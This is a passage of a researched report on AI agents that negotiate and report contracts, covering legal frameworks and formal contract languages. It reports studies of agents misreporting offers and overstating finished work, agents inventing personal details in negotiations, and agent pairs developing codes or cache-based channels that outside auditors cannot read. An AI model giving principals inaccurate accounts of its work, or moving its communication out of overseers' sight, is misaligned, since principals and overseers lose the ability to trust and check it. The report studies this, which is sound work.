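Only one of Liu's measures concerns what agents tell their principals. It is the share of episodes in which an agent asked the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty had not offered. The rate ranged from 0% to 27% but was at most 7% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, which also had far more trouble than the others producing correctly formatted messages.

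Liu sensibly does not count this as a breach. Suppose the mill has offered $0.92 and the bakery's agent asks the owner to approve $0.88. The agent may have misreported the offer, or it may be asking permission to propose $0.88, as a careful agent should. An automatic check that compares only the amounts can't distinguish the two. The measure also misses every other kind of false report, so it is a weak substitute for a judge that reads the messages.

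Unauthorised deals are the easiest of the three failures to prevent. Liu tested Qwen3.5-9B with added code that checked every binding step against the mandate, and this removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. A checklist of duties in the model's instructions didn't significantly change its overall score. The code didn't check the agent's messages, so it didn't prevent leaked limits and couldn't have caught a false report.

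These results come from open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, with extended reasoning off or set low. Each model played each scenario once. Liu tested no leading commercial model, so the 48% doesn't estimate the breach rate of the agents that large companies now use.

### Worse prices and the same fairness rating

Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market in which agents made 186 deals for 69 employees, gives the clearest evidence about bad deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges.

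For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $35 with a Haiku agent. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Twenty-eight of them had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

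This result can be explained without false reports. The survey showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, but a correct list of deals doesn't include the price a better negotiator would have got. Even a faithful rendering of an agreement can't supply that price, so a principal who wants to know it has to get other quotes.

Haiku 4.5 also misreported in 46.0% of its runs in PRESENT. Someone who relied on such an agent for both the bargaining and the report could get a worse price and an inaccurate account of it. Project Deal can't show how often that happens, because its agents never went back to their principals for approval. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

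The transcripts did contain invented details. One agent, slow to reply to another about a day out with a dog, said it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic thinks the model made up this and other details while playing the part of a person online. A principal who saw only a list of agreed terms would not know that the agent had said this in their name.

Better instructions may do little to prevent bad deals. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got. In Project Swap's book market, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did. Neither experiment measured whether agents described their deals accurately.

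### What happens when agents report on longer work

The best evidence from real users comes from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 435 reports that coding agents had given developers in recorded sessions and compared them with logs of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

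The gap between this 37% and the 13% from PRESENT does not show that coding agents are less honest. Reports on programming tasks are longer and contain nearly six checkable claims on average, any of which could be wrong. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the evidence, even if nobody has shown them to be false. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and one researcher labelled the reports while another checked the labels.

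To see what kinds of false claim occur, the researchers used a separate set of 339 that agents had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent overstated what it had achieved. The actions behind such a claim were often real. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, sent the result off and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, and the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

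Agents that handle contracts have many chances to make the same mistake. Suppose the bakery's owner decides in October to end the flour contract, and the agent emails the mill's sales address and reports "renewal cancelled". If the contract requires notice to a different address, the renewal goes ahead and the bakery owes at least $2,160 for 2028. It would be safer for the agent to report that it sent notice to the sales address on 20 October and that the mill has not yet confirmed it.

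The remaining claims included wrong counts and misread test results (13.3%), real results credited to the wrong thing (8.3%) and unsupported technical explanations (12.4%). One agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 after it added 4. When the developer questioned this, the agent recounted and found 10.

That developer noticed because the arithmetic was plainly wrong. After a user noticed a problem, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and a median of about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The set contains only claims that someone caught, so it probably has too few hard-to-see errors. In a contract, those would include a plausible but wrong notice date.

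### Whether stronger models misreport less

Stronger models get better deals, as Project Deal showed for Opus and Haiku. They may also stay more reliably within the limits set by their principals. In Liu's test, Qwen3.5-0.8B exceeded the principal's limit in 26% of episodes, compared with 5% for the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. But the pattern is uneven, and Liu found no statistically significant trend with size for any duty within either the Qwen or the Gemma family.

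Almost all the evidence comparing misreporting by stronger and weaker models comes from the eight models in PRESENT, where stronger models did not consistently misreport less. Claude Sonnet 5 misreported about a third as often as the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, which fits the idea that misreporting becomes less common as models improve. But Sonnet 5 still misreported about three times as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash and five times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. Among the Qwen models, 3.7 Plus misreported no less often than 3.6 Plus, while 3.8 Flash, which its makers promote for low cost, misreported a third as often as either. These differences could come from companies' training methods as well as from the models' abilities, and the experiment can't separate the two.

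The comparison doesn't include the makers' top models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 helped run the study but did not negotiate in it, and Liu tested only open-weight models. A company that plans to use a top model would have to measure the model's misreporting rate itself.

General progress may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of developers' sessions in which inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems that developers raised with their agents. This share could grow even if reports aren't getting worse, as long as agents improve faster at the work than at describing it. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a gap could arise because training can reward working code and a confident statement that the job is finished, while the accuracy of that statement is harder to score.

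Even a low rate of misreporting adds up when nobody reads the transcripts. If a company's agent matched GPT-5.6 Terra's 1.3% rate and closed 1,000 deals a month, about 13 negotiations a month would include a misreport, and the company couldn't identify them from the reports alone.

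## Deciding which version of the agreement binds

When a company discovers that its agent's report was false, what it owes depends on which version of the agreement binds. The parties should settle this before anyone writes a rendering. Suppose the signed prose of the flour contract sets half price for any shortfall, but the invoicing code charges full price. In a month when the bakery takes 300 kg, the code adds $90 to the bill instead of the $45 set in the prose. If the prose binds, the mill has broken the contract and must give back $45. If the code binds, the bakery owes the full $90, and the prose its owner relied on was wrong.

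Whichever version binds is the agreement record. A rendering that accurately follows some other version will still mislead its reader.

### Four arrangements

Lawyers first worked through this problem for smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically. *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes three forms that a legally binding smart contract can take. The parties can write the agreement in ordinary language and use code only to carry it out, write all of it in code, or write some terms in each. Another option is a Ricardian contract, a single signed document that contains both legal text and machine-readable fields.

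If the prose version governs, principals and judges can both read the binding terms, but whoever runs the software must keep it consistent with the text. Prose can also leave out details that the code needs, such as which price a 5% increase applies to.

If the code governs, both companies' systems work from the same terms and nobody has to translate them. But the bakery's owner probably can't read those terms. This also creates a legal risk with consumers. Castle (2022), in *Smart Contracts*, warns that a British business may fail the transparency test in consumer law if it doesn't explain its code in suitable ordinary language.

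A mixed contract can keep the price formula in code and a promise such as "flour suitable for bread" in prose. It then needs a rule of precedence stating which version prevails if the code and prose conflict. Taylor Wessing's *Drafting and negotiating smart contracts* stresses that the rule matters most when the same term appears in both. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, suggests putting key terms in writing and stating which version prevails, according to Forsters' *No statutory reform needed for smart legal contracts*.

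Ian Grigg introduced the Ricardian contract in 1996 as part of a payment system called Ricardo. Because the parties sign the text and the data together, neither can later produce a different text and claim it belongs with the data. The two parts can still contradict each other, so a Ricardian contract also needs a rule for which one takes precedence.

Suppose the bakery and the mill both sign the agent's sentence, "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year", as the prose of their contract, while the code or data contains all the terms, including renewal. Neither gives notice, and the bakery wants no flour in 2028.

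| Arrangement | Does the contract renew? | Owed for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose governs | no, it ends on 31 December 2027 | nothing |
| Code governs | yes | at least $2,160 |
| Both bind, and prose prevails in a conflict | unclear, because "for one year" may or may not conflict with a renewal term | disputed |
| Ricardian contract | depends on its rule of precedence, or on how a court reads the two parts together | disputed |

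Even the first result isn't certain. A court can rectify a document, correcting it to match what both sides had agreed, and the mill could use the transcript to show that the agents had settled on renewal. Castle reports that the Law Commission expects rectification to become more prominent, because code can differ from what the parties intended in many ways.

In the original example, however, the agent sent its sentence privately to the owner, and the mill never saw it. The sentence therefore wasn't a version of the contract, and the renewal binds the bakery under all four arrangements. A rule that the prose version governs protects the owner only if they read that version.

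The third row also shows that a rule about conflicts is too narrow, because one version may simply be silent. A better clause for the flour contract would be:

> If the prose and the data differ, the prose prevails. A payment or duty that appears only in the data does not bind the party who would have to perform it.

Making the prose version binding gives the mill a reason to check that it includes the renewal before the mill's agent accepts. The rule would be bad if the bakery's agent wrote the prose and nobody at the mill checked it, since the agent could release the bakery from a duty by omitting it. Both sides should check the same text before either accepts.

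Two AI agents, each with its own incorporated company, have already made a Ricardian contract with each other. ClawBank and Shodai, which announced the deal on 18 June 2026, call it the first of its kind. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* describes a small deal for a logo, with one milestone. The agents negotiated in plain language, signed through an ordinary e-signature service and tied the agreement to a program that executes when the milestone is met. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* calls the deal an early test of whether agents can act as commercial counterparties. The deal is a weak test of whether text and code stay consistent, because a contract with one milestone leaves little room for the two to differ.

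### How a court would read code

Even when the code governs, someone still has to interpret it, because a program can do something neither party intended. The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) recommends that courts ask what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", someone who knows the programming language. An expert would explain what the code appeared to instruct the computer to do, but the judge would still decide the legal question.

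The Law Commission gives the example of a program that transfers 10 ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bob to Alice every week. After an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language, the program transfers only five in week three. Under the reasonable coder test, Alice can argue that the code meant 10 and that Bob is in breach, which she could not do if code meant whatever a working computer did with it. She might still lose, since Bob could reply that he owed 10 only while the platform was working normally.

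The test fails if the parties put their terms in machine code, which even an expert can't read. The code then means whatever it does when it runs. The Law Commission thinks few parties would intend this, but suggests that parties specify that their terms are in the source code, the version that programmers write and read.

Structured messages raise a related problem, because they often combine fields that software reads with notes that it ignores. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *HMRC v Tooth* (2021). A taxpayer had entered a loss in the wrong box of a tax return and explained this in a space for comments. The tax authority's computer could read only the boxes, and the authority argued that the comments shouldn't affect the meaning of the entries. The court rejected this, holding that a document in English means the same thing whether a person or a computer reads it,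 though its reasoning did not extend to documents in computer language. If the mill's agent enters "12 months" in a renewal field and adds the note "only if the bakery confirms", the bakery has a good argument that the note counts.

A party that is right about what the agreement means may still be unable to stop the payments. If a program pays the mill automatically every month in 2028, a court order can't halt it unless someone built in a way to stop it, so Castle advises parties to insist on one. Payments recorded on a blockchain are even harder to undo because nobody can erase the entries. A court would have to order an equal payment back or award the value in money.

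### What statutes and model laws provide

Contract law in many countries already accepts agreements that no human reviewed. In the United States, nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The term covers any program that acts without human review, including programs much simpler than today's AI agents.

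Section 10 of the Act lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. An owner who typed 5,000 kg instead of 500 into the mill's ordering system and never saw a confirmation page could use this right. The right wouldn't help an owner whose own agent failed to mention the renewal, because that owner made no mistake in dealing with the mill's system.

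Two companies could use another rule in the same section. Suppose the bakery and the mill agree on a procedure for detecting errors in the records they send each other, and only the bakery follows it. If the mill would have found an error by following the procedure too, the bakery can avoid the effect of the faulty record. The rule covers errors in transmission between the parties, so it doesn't cover what an agent privately tells its owner.

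The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers in more detail who bears the result. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide. It is a template for national legislation, so it has no force until a state enacts it. A contract can be valid even if it was formed without human review (article 5) or written in computer code (article 6). Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This applies even if the result was unexpected or the user didn't know about each step.

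Article 8 softens that rule, but states can choose whether to adopt it. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If a fault made the bakery's agent accept flour at $90 per kg instead of $0.90, the bakery could probably satisfy both conditions. The renewal is much harder to escape, because renewal clauses are common in supply contracts and the mill had no reason to think the bakery's owner didn't know about this one.

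Consumers may eventually get more protection. In May 2025, the European Law Institute, an association that drafts model rules for legislators, published rules on digital assistants that buy things for consumers. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or to let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits a consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from what they could reasonably expect. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some provisions might be rigid enough to hold back innovation. These rules aren't law either, and they wouldn't protect the bakery because it is a business.

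### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

In many legal systems, a party can escape a contract if it made a serious mistake about the terms and the other side knew. When two programs make the contract, the people on both sides may not know about it at the time. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the market prices that the exchange relied on. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software then closed out two other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at roughly that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

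Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known. The majority considered the state of mind of the person who had programmed B2C2's software. In the passage that Castle quotes, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake". It also asked whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority found that he was not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any sensible trader who saw those prices would have recognised a mistake at once, so the trades should be reversible.

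The bakery would almost certainly fail the majority's test. Many buyers knowingly accept renewal clauses, so the mill's programmer couldn't have expected that only mistaken buyers would accept one. The result might be different if the mill had designed its agent to hide the renewal in a field the mill knew buyers' agents tended to ignore, but the bakery would have to prove that.

The case is also hard to apply to language models. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the programmer's intentions were good evidence about the offers. No programmer chooses what a language model will offer in a particular negotiation. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for determining state of mind from how someone designed a system and the circumstances in which they used it, but decided to leave the question to judges. Anyone whose agent negotiates large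 contracts should therefore keep records of its instructions and settings, which may become the best evidence of what they knew and intended.

### When an agent misdescribes its own deal

A principal is usually bound by terms that their own agent misdescribed to them, because a contract generally depends on what each side appeared to agree to. The mill's agent saw an acceptance of all the terms and could not see the message to the owner. The same is true if the owner approved the deal after reading a false summary, because the mill received an ordinary approval.

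Treating the AI as a legal agent wouldn't free the owner from the agreement. Someone who employs a human agent normally has to honour deals within that agent's authority, even if the agent then lies about them. In any case, Castle reports that the Law Commission rejected the idea that a program can be a legal agent, because an agent needs a mind. UNCITRAL likewise treats automated systems as tools.

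The owner is in a stronger position if the mill knows the limits of the agent's mandate. If the bakery tells the mill in advance that its agent may not accept automatic renewal, the mill can hardly claim to have relied on the agent's acceptance. Disclosing a price limit would weaken the bakery's bargaining position, as Liu's negotiation tests showed, but disclosing a ban on automatic renewal would do little harm.

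The two companies can also divide the risk by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that the European Law Institute is developing with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 draft, which the institute has not yet adopted, makes each party responsible for its own system's actions and gives four options for "unexpected outcomes". These could be defined as actions that go outside the limits the user has set.

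| Option | What happens after an unexpected outcome |
|---|---|
| A | it does not bind the user |
| B | the user objects promptly, and both parties may agree to set it aside |
| C | it does not bind the user, who must promptly reject it or may choose to accept it |
| D | it does not bind the user who promptly rejects it, but does bind one who fails to |

If the bakery's mandate ruled out renewal and its agent accepted one anyway, option A would free the bakery even if it gave no notice. Option D is fairer to the mill, which would otherwise have to plan for 2028 without knowing whether it had a customer. But an owner who has read only "for one year" doesn't know there is anything to reject, and by the time the first invoice for 2028 arrives, the mill could argue that it is too late to object. Options that depend on prompt notice therefore work only if the agent's reports are faithful.

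None of the four options covers a lawful deal with a bad report. If the mandate allowed renewals, accepting one wasn't an unexpected outcome. The draft deals with actions that form or perform a contract between the companies, so it doesn't cover the report either.

The owner's remaining remedy is against the agent's provider. UNCITRAL's Model Law does not affect such claims, so they depend on the provider's terms and on national law. The bakery would need to show that the provider had promised accurate reports or owed a duty of care, and that the bad report caused the loss. It could claim the $2,160 if it would otherwise have given notice, but it has lost little if it would have bought flour from the mill in 2028 anyway.

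Providers of business software commonly cap the damages they will pay. If the agent costs $20 a month and the cap equals a year's fees, the bakery would recover at most $240 and bear the other $1,920 of its loss. A company that relies on agents for larger contracts should negotiate a higher cap for false or incomplete reports. It is uncertain how courts will treat these claims. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Professor Hoffman observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, and it is an open question whether that will be enough here.

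### Promises made only in the transcript

A promise, such as the mill's Tuesday deliveries, can appear in the transcript but not in the agreement record. Many commercial contracts address this with an "entire agreement" clause, under which the document is the whole agreement and replaces anything the parties said earlier.

Under section 2-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, an earlier promise can't contradict a final written contract. It can add a consistent term, unless the parties meant the document to be complete. The bakery could therefore argue that the Tuesday promise still counts, but it would probably lose if the contract had an entire agreement clause. English courts also enforce these clauses, and held in *Inntrepreneur v East Crown* (2000) that one can deprive a side promise of legal force.

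The transcript still matters because a party can use it to seek rectification if both agents agreed on Tuesdays and the software dropped the term by mistake. In English law, an entire agreement clause also doesn't by itself rule out a claim for misrepresentation. If the mill's agent falsely said that the flour was organic and the bakery bought it for that reason, the bakery may have a claim even though the contract doesn't mention organic flour. This is a real risk for whoever deploys the agent, since agents in Anthropic's office market invented details.

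The safest course is to show the principal, before the contract is final, any promises the agents discussed but left out of it. A rendering can list each one on a separate line, such as "Discussed but not in the contract: delivery on Tuesdays." The principal can then ask the agent to get the promise added. The contract should also require later changes to go into a new version of the agreement record, so that a casual message between the agents doesn't start an argument about whether they have changed the price.

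### Proving which terms applied

A rule of precedence helps little if the parties disagree about which documents it applies to. For example, the mill might present a version with a renewal clause that the bakery's version lacks. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026, describes an open standard meant to prevent such disputes. The association, which administers arbitration and mediation, maintains the standard with the company Integra Ledger. Google and IBM are among the founding contributors.

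Before an agent commits, it fetches the terms for that transaction and checks them against a fingerprint, a short code calculated from their exact contents. The payment then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and see whether it matches the one in the payment. A seller takes part by publishing a file, at a fixed web address, that links to its terms. A sample file in a draft of the Legal Context Protocol also has fields for the fingerprint, for whether the buyer must accept the terms, and for how the parties will resolve disputes.

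The association says that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable or set anyone's terms. The protocol also doesn't determine whether the prose or the data prevails if they conflict. If the fingerprint covers only a data file, the proof doesn't cover any prose the mill sends with it. The bakery and the mill should therefore put the prose, the data and the rule for which one prevails in the same fingerprinted document.

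In the renewal dispute, the fingerprint would help the mill by proving that the terms the bakery's agent accepted included the renewal. It could also help the bakery in a claim against the agent's provider, by proving what an accurate report would have contained. But the protocol keeps no copy of the agent's report to its owner, so the bakery also needs to save that report.

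## Writing the agreement in a language with a fixed meaning

A fingerprint can prove which words the two agents accepted, but not what those words mean, such as whether 5% increases compound. A formal contract language prevents this kind of dispute because each valid contract has one defined meaning that software can compute. Two companies that enter the same purchases therefore get the same bill.

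The fixed meaning may still be the wrong one. Somebody has to translate what the agents agreed into the formal language, and a program will apply a mistranslated term as reliably as a correct one.

### Why the agents' messages make a poor record

A transcript includes every rejected offer, and it can also become unreadable. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The networks first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other to win more points. When the researchers let both sides learn from this practice, the messages drifted away from human language. The score depended only on who got which items, so the networks gained no points for writing readable English. The researchers therefore kept one of the two networks fixed and regularly retrained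 the other on the human conversations.

After the conversation, each agent separately stated who got what. These statements, rather than the conversation, established the result, and both agents scored zero if the statements conflicted.

Current models can invent codes without retraining. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a cooperative task in which one agent saw a sick alien's symptoms and the other had the list of treatments. Their messages could total at most 2,000 characters per round in some runs and 150 in others. The agents kept to English under the 2,000-character limit, but they often developed codes when they were limited to 150 and could discuss their wording between rounds. One pair of GPT-5.4 agents eventually wrote "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces of the cube-shaped alien, starting on the left. A pair of Claude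 Opus 4.7 agents wrote the same instruction as "TONE6lg12 bell-ring", so an auditor who had learned one pair's code would have to start again with the other's.

Using its codes, that Opus pair succeeded in 80% of its rounds, while another Opus pair that used abbreviated English ran out of characters and succeeded in none. Nobody had asked the agents to hide anything. Agents that trade every month under orders to keep costs down could face similar pressure, although the agents in this experiment were cooperating and did not bargain over prices.

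Other researchers have agents communicate without text. As a language model works, it keeps a numerical record of what it has processed, called a KV cache. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), one agent passes its cache directly to another, which continues from there without reading a message. Agents can exchange far more information this way, but as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, a third party can no longer read the exchange.

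For now, the technique is better suited to agents within one company than to agents acting for a bakery and a mill. *Agent Primitives* tested it only between agents running on the same model. A related method passes on a model's intermediate calculations and needs a receiver with a similar internal design, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026).

A company can require its agents to negotiate in English, which helps anyone who later reads the transcript. But whatever form the conversation takes, the agreement record should be a separate document that both agents confirm at the end.

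### Four kinds of formal language

The fragments below are simplified and would need more detail to run.

One kind of language treats a contract as a combination of payments. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, created a library of building blocks for financial contracts, along with rules for calculating a contract's value from the values of its parts. *Representing Financial Contracts* uses such blocks to write a promise of $5 on Tuesday in return for a hamburger today. From the bakery's side, the flour for March would look like this:

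```
and  ( 500 kg of flour in March )
     ( give ( $450 on 31 March ) )
```

Here "and" joins two smaller contracts, and "give" turns a payment the bakery would receive into one it has to make. Another block, "or", lets a party choose between two contracts and could express the mill's right to raise the price. These languages work well for questions about value but are more awkward for terms such as a notice date, which depend on whether one side has told the other something.

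A contract can also be a state machine. This is a list of the situations the parties can be in, the events that can occur, and the situation that each event leads to. Flood and Goodenough (2015), in *Contract as Automaton*, wrote a $1,000 loan with two repayments in this form. Part of it works as follows:

```
payment 1 due      + a day passes         -> payment missed
payment missed     + lender gives notice  -> borrower notified
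borrower notified  + borrower pays $550   -> payment 2 accruing
borrower notified  + two days pass        -> full $1,075 due
```

If all goes well, seven events take the loan from signing to full repayment. The complete state machine has 27 states and 20 kinds of event, because most of it deals with missed payments, broken promises, bankruptcy and lawsuits. Because the machine stores only its current state, software can easily go through all 540 pairs of state and event and confirm that each has a defined result.

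Such a check doesn't show that the results are right. The loan requires the borrower's assets to exceed its liabilities, but the table of events describes one event as "Borrower's assets exceed its liabilities", and the machine responds by putting the borrower in default. Flood and Goodenough clearly meant the opposite, but a program that followed the description would put every solvent borrower in default.

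Other languages describe what each party must, may or must not do. Symboleo, a language for legal contracts, is one of them. According to *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024), its grammar has about 70 rules, and the main legal content of a Symboleo contract consists of obligations and powers in an if-then form. An obligation is a duty to act, and a power is a right to change the other party's legal position. In a similar notation, two terms of the flour contract would be:

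```
obligation of the bakery
   if    it buys less than 400 kg in a month
   then  it pays half price on the difference

power of the mill
   if    a later quarter begins
   then  it may raise the price by up to 5%
```

The distinction helps detect softened duties, which measures of text similarity can miss. In a language like this one, replacing "must" with "may" means the clause is no longer an obligation, and a simple comparison of the two versions would detect the change.

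Many laws and contracts set a general rule and then list exceptions to it. Catala, a programming language for legislation such as tax law, and L4, a language for both laws and contracts, are designed to keep this structure. Suppose the agents add a term that protects the bakery when the mill can't deliver:

```
rule       shortfall charge = half price × (400 kg - kg bought)
exception  if the mill delivers less than the bakery ordered,
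           shortfall charge = 0
```

A lawyer can compare each rule or exception with the clause it came from. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, Catala stops with an error, so the drafters have to decide which one takes priority.

The same contract can often be written in more than one of the four kinds. For example, the website of SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, has a version of Flood and Goodenough's loan agreement written as rules, in which an event starts a new state if certain facts hold. The flour contract combines a few deadlines with some arithmetic, so a state machine with a formula for the monthly bill suits it well.

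### The flour contract as a state machine

The flour contract needs four main states. It is *open* while either side can still stop the renewal, *ending* once someone gives notice, *renewed* once the notice date has passed without notice, and *ended* when no more purchases can be made.

| State | Event | Next state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | either side gives notice by 1 November 2027 | Ending | no renewal |
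| Open | 1 November 2027 passes without notice | Renewed | minimum purchase continues through 2028 |
| Open, Ending or Renewed | a later quarter begins and the mill raises the price | no change | new price is at most 1.05 × the old price |
| Open, Ending or Renewed | a month ends | no change | the mill bills the bakery for that month |
| Ending | 31 December 2027 passes | Ended | only unpaid bills remain |
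| Renewed | 31 December 2028 passes | Ended | only unpaid bills remain |

The machine also has to store the current price and the amount bought each month. Flood and Goodenough avoided stored numbers by writing the loan's repayments as fixed sums. That isn't practical for flour, because the mill can choose any increase from 0% to 5%, and every possible price would need its own set of states.

Each bill has its own state machine and is unpaid, late or paid. An unpaid bill becomes late when it is more than 14 days overdue, and the late charge then applies until the bakery pays. A single machine for the contract and all twelve bills would be too large to manage, because the bills alone have 531,441 possible combinations of states.

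A single formula gives the monthly bill:

```
bill = price × kg bought
       + half the price × (400 - kg bought, or 0 if negative)
```

### What software can work out from it

Suppose the bakery closes for most of March and buys only 100 kg. The price is still $0.90 a kilo, so the flour costs $90. The 300 kg shortfall adds $135 at $0.45 a kilo, bringing the bill to $225. The bakery effectively pays $2.25 a kilo. If the same thing happened in October, after three full increases, the bill would be $260.47.

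A spreadsheet could do this calculation. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can also answer questions about every possible course of events. The bakery's owner, who never wants to pay more than $1.00 a kilo, could use one to check whether the contract ever allows a higher price. The solver would search for a permitted series of increases that takes the price above this limit, and would find that this can first happen on 1 October 2027. Three increases of about 3.6% would be enough. If the owner's limit is part of the mandate, the agent can run this test before accepting the contract.

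Writing the machine also exposes gaps in the record. The contract charges for payments more than 14 days late but doesn't state when a payment is due. If the March bill is due on 31 March, a payment on 20 April is 20 days late and incurs the charge, but if the bakery has 30 days to pay, the same payment is on time.

Rounding is another gap. A 5% increase takes the price to $0.945, and a mill that invoices in whole cents can't round this up to $0.95, because that would exceed 5%. If the mill rounds down every quarter, the most it can charge for the year's 6,000 kg falls from $5,818.67 to $5,760. The $58.67 difference is larger than the $50 that the bakery's owner might set as the threshold for a material term.

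The most serious gap is that the bakery pays for the mill's own failures. If the bakery orders 500 kg and the mill can deliver only 300, the formula adds $45 for the missing 100 kg. The exception in the earlier fragment would fix this, but the agents have to agree to it. They could easily have overlooked the problem in a prose contract, because everyone would assume that a buyer doesn't pay for the seller's failure.

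A table doesn't reveal every gap. In Flood and Goodenough's machine, an event with no rule of its own leaves the contract in its current state. That is sensible for irrelevant events, such as a change in the oil price. But if a flood destroys the mill, a machine with the same default will keep billing the bakery for its minimum purchase every month.

### Terms that need a person's judgement

A promise to use "reasonable efforts" can't be turned into a formula, because what is reasonable depends on facts that nobody can list in advance. Good faith is even harder to formalize. American law requires it in the performance of every contract for the sale of goods, so it can affect how a party uses a right that looks unconditional. Nor can the parties list events they don't foresee. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that people have to decide case by case what the terms cover.

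Removing terms like "reasonable efforts" would make a contract easier to compute but often worse. If snow closes the road, a mill that must deliver by 8 a.m. breaks the contract, while one that must make reasonable efforts to deliver by then probably doesn't. This flexibility leaves the parties with some uncertainty about the outcome.

Flood and Goodenough argue for stricter drafting. They say a well-drafted financial contract should be a state machine, and that the further a contract is from one, the worse its drafting may be. But their machine also depends on people. When someone files a lawsuit, the loan moves to a final state in which the court's decision replaces the machine's result. In contracts for financial derivatives, they write, a committee decides whether a "credit event" such as a failure to pay has occurred, and the contract can then continue automatically.

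The same method works for open-textured terms. The agreement record can keep the term as marked text and specify who interprets it and what follows from each answer. Suppose the mill promises to try to deliver early in the month:

```
text        "The mill will make reasonable efforts to deliver
             in the first week of each month."
decided by  an arbitrator, if either side asks
if broken   no minimum purchase for that month
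meanwhile   bills continue as normal
```

Software can't decide whether the mill's efforts were reasonable, but it can calculate what depends on the answer. In the month when the bakery buys only 100 kg, a ruling against the mill reduces the bill from $225 to $90. A similar entry can cover unforeseen events by letting either side ask the arbitrator to suspend the contract.

The drawback of this solution is that every answer the software gives depends on judgements nobody has made yet. A bill should therefore list any marked terms that could change it, and a rendering should quote those terms word for word, since a paraphrase could alter a phrase that an arbitrator will have to interpret. A contract that is mostly marked text gains little from a formal language.

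Even ordinary clauses depend on unstated assumptions more often than they seem to. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) started from a set of questions about real confidentiality agreements. Each question is whether a clause supports, contradicts or leaves open a given statement. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would probably say that this limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement. Logically, the clause leaves that open, because it doesn't say that the agreement defines the purpose.

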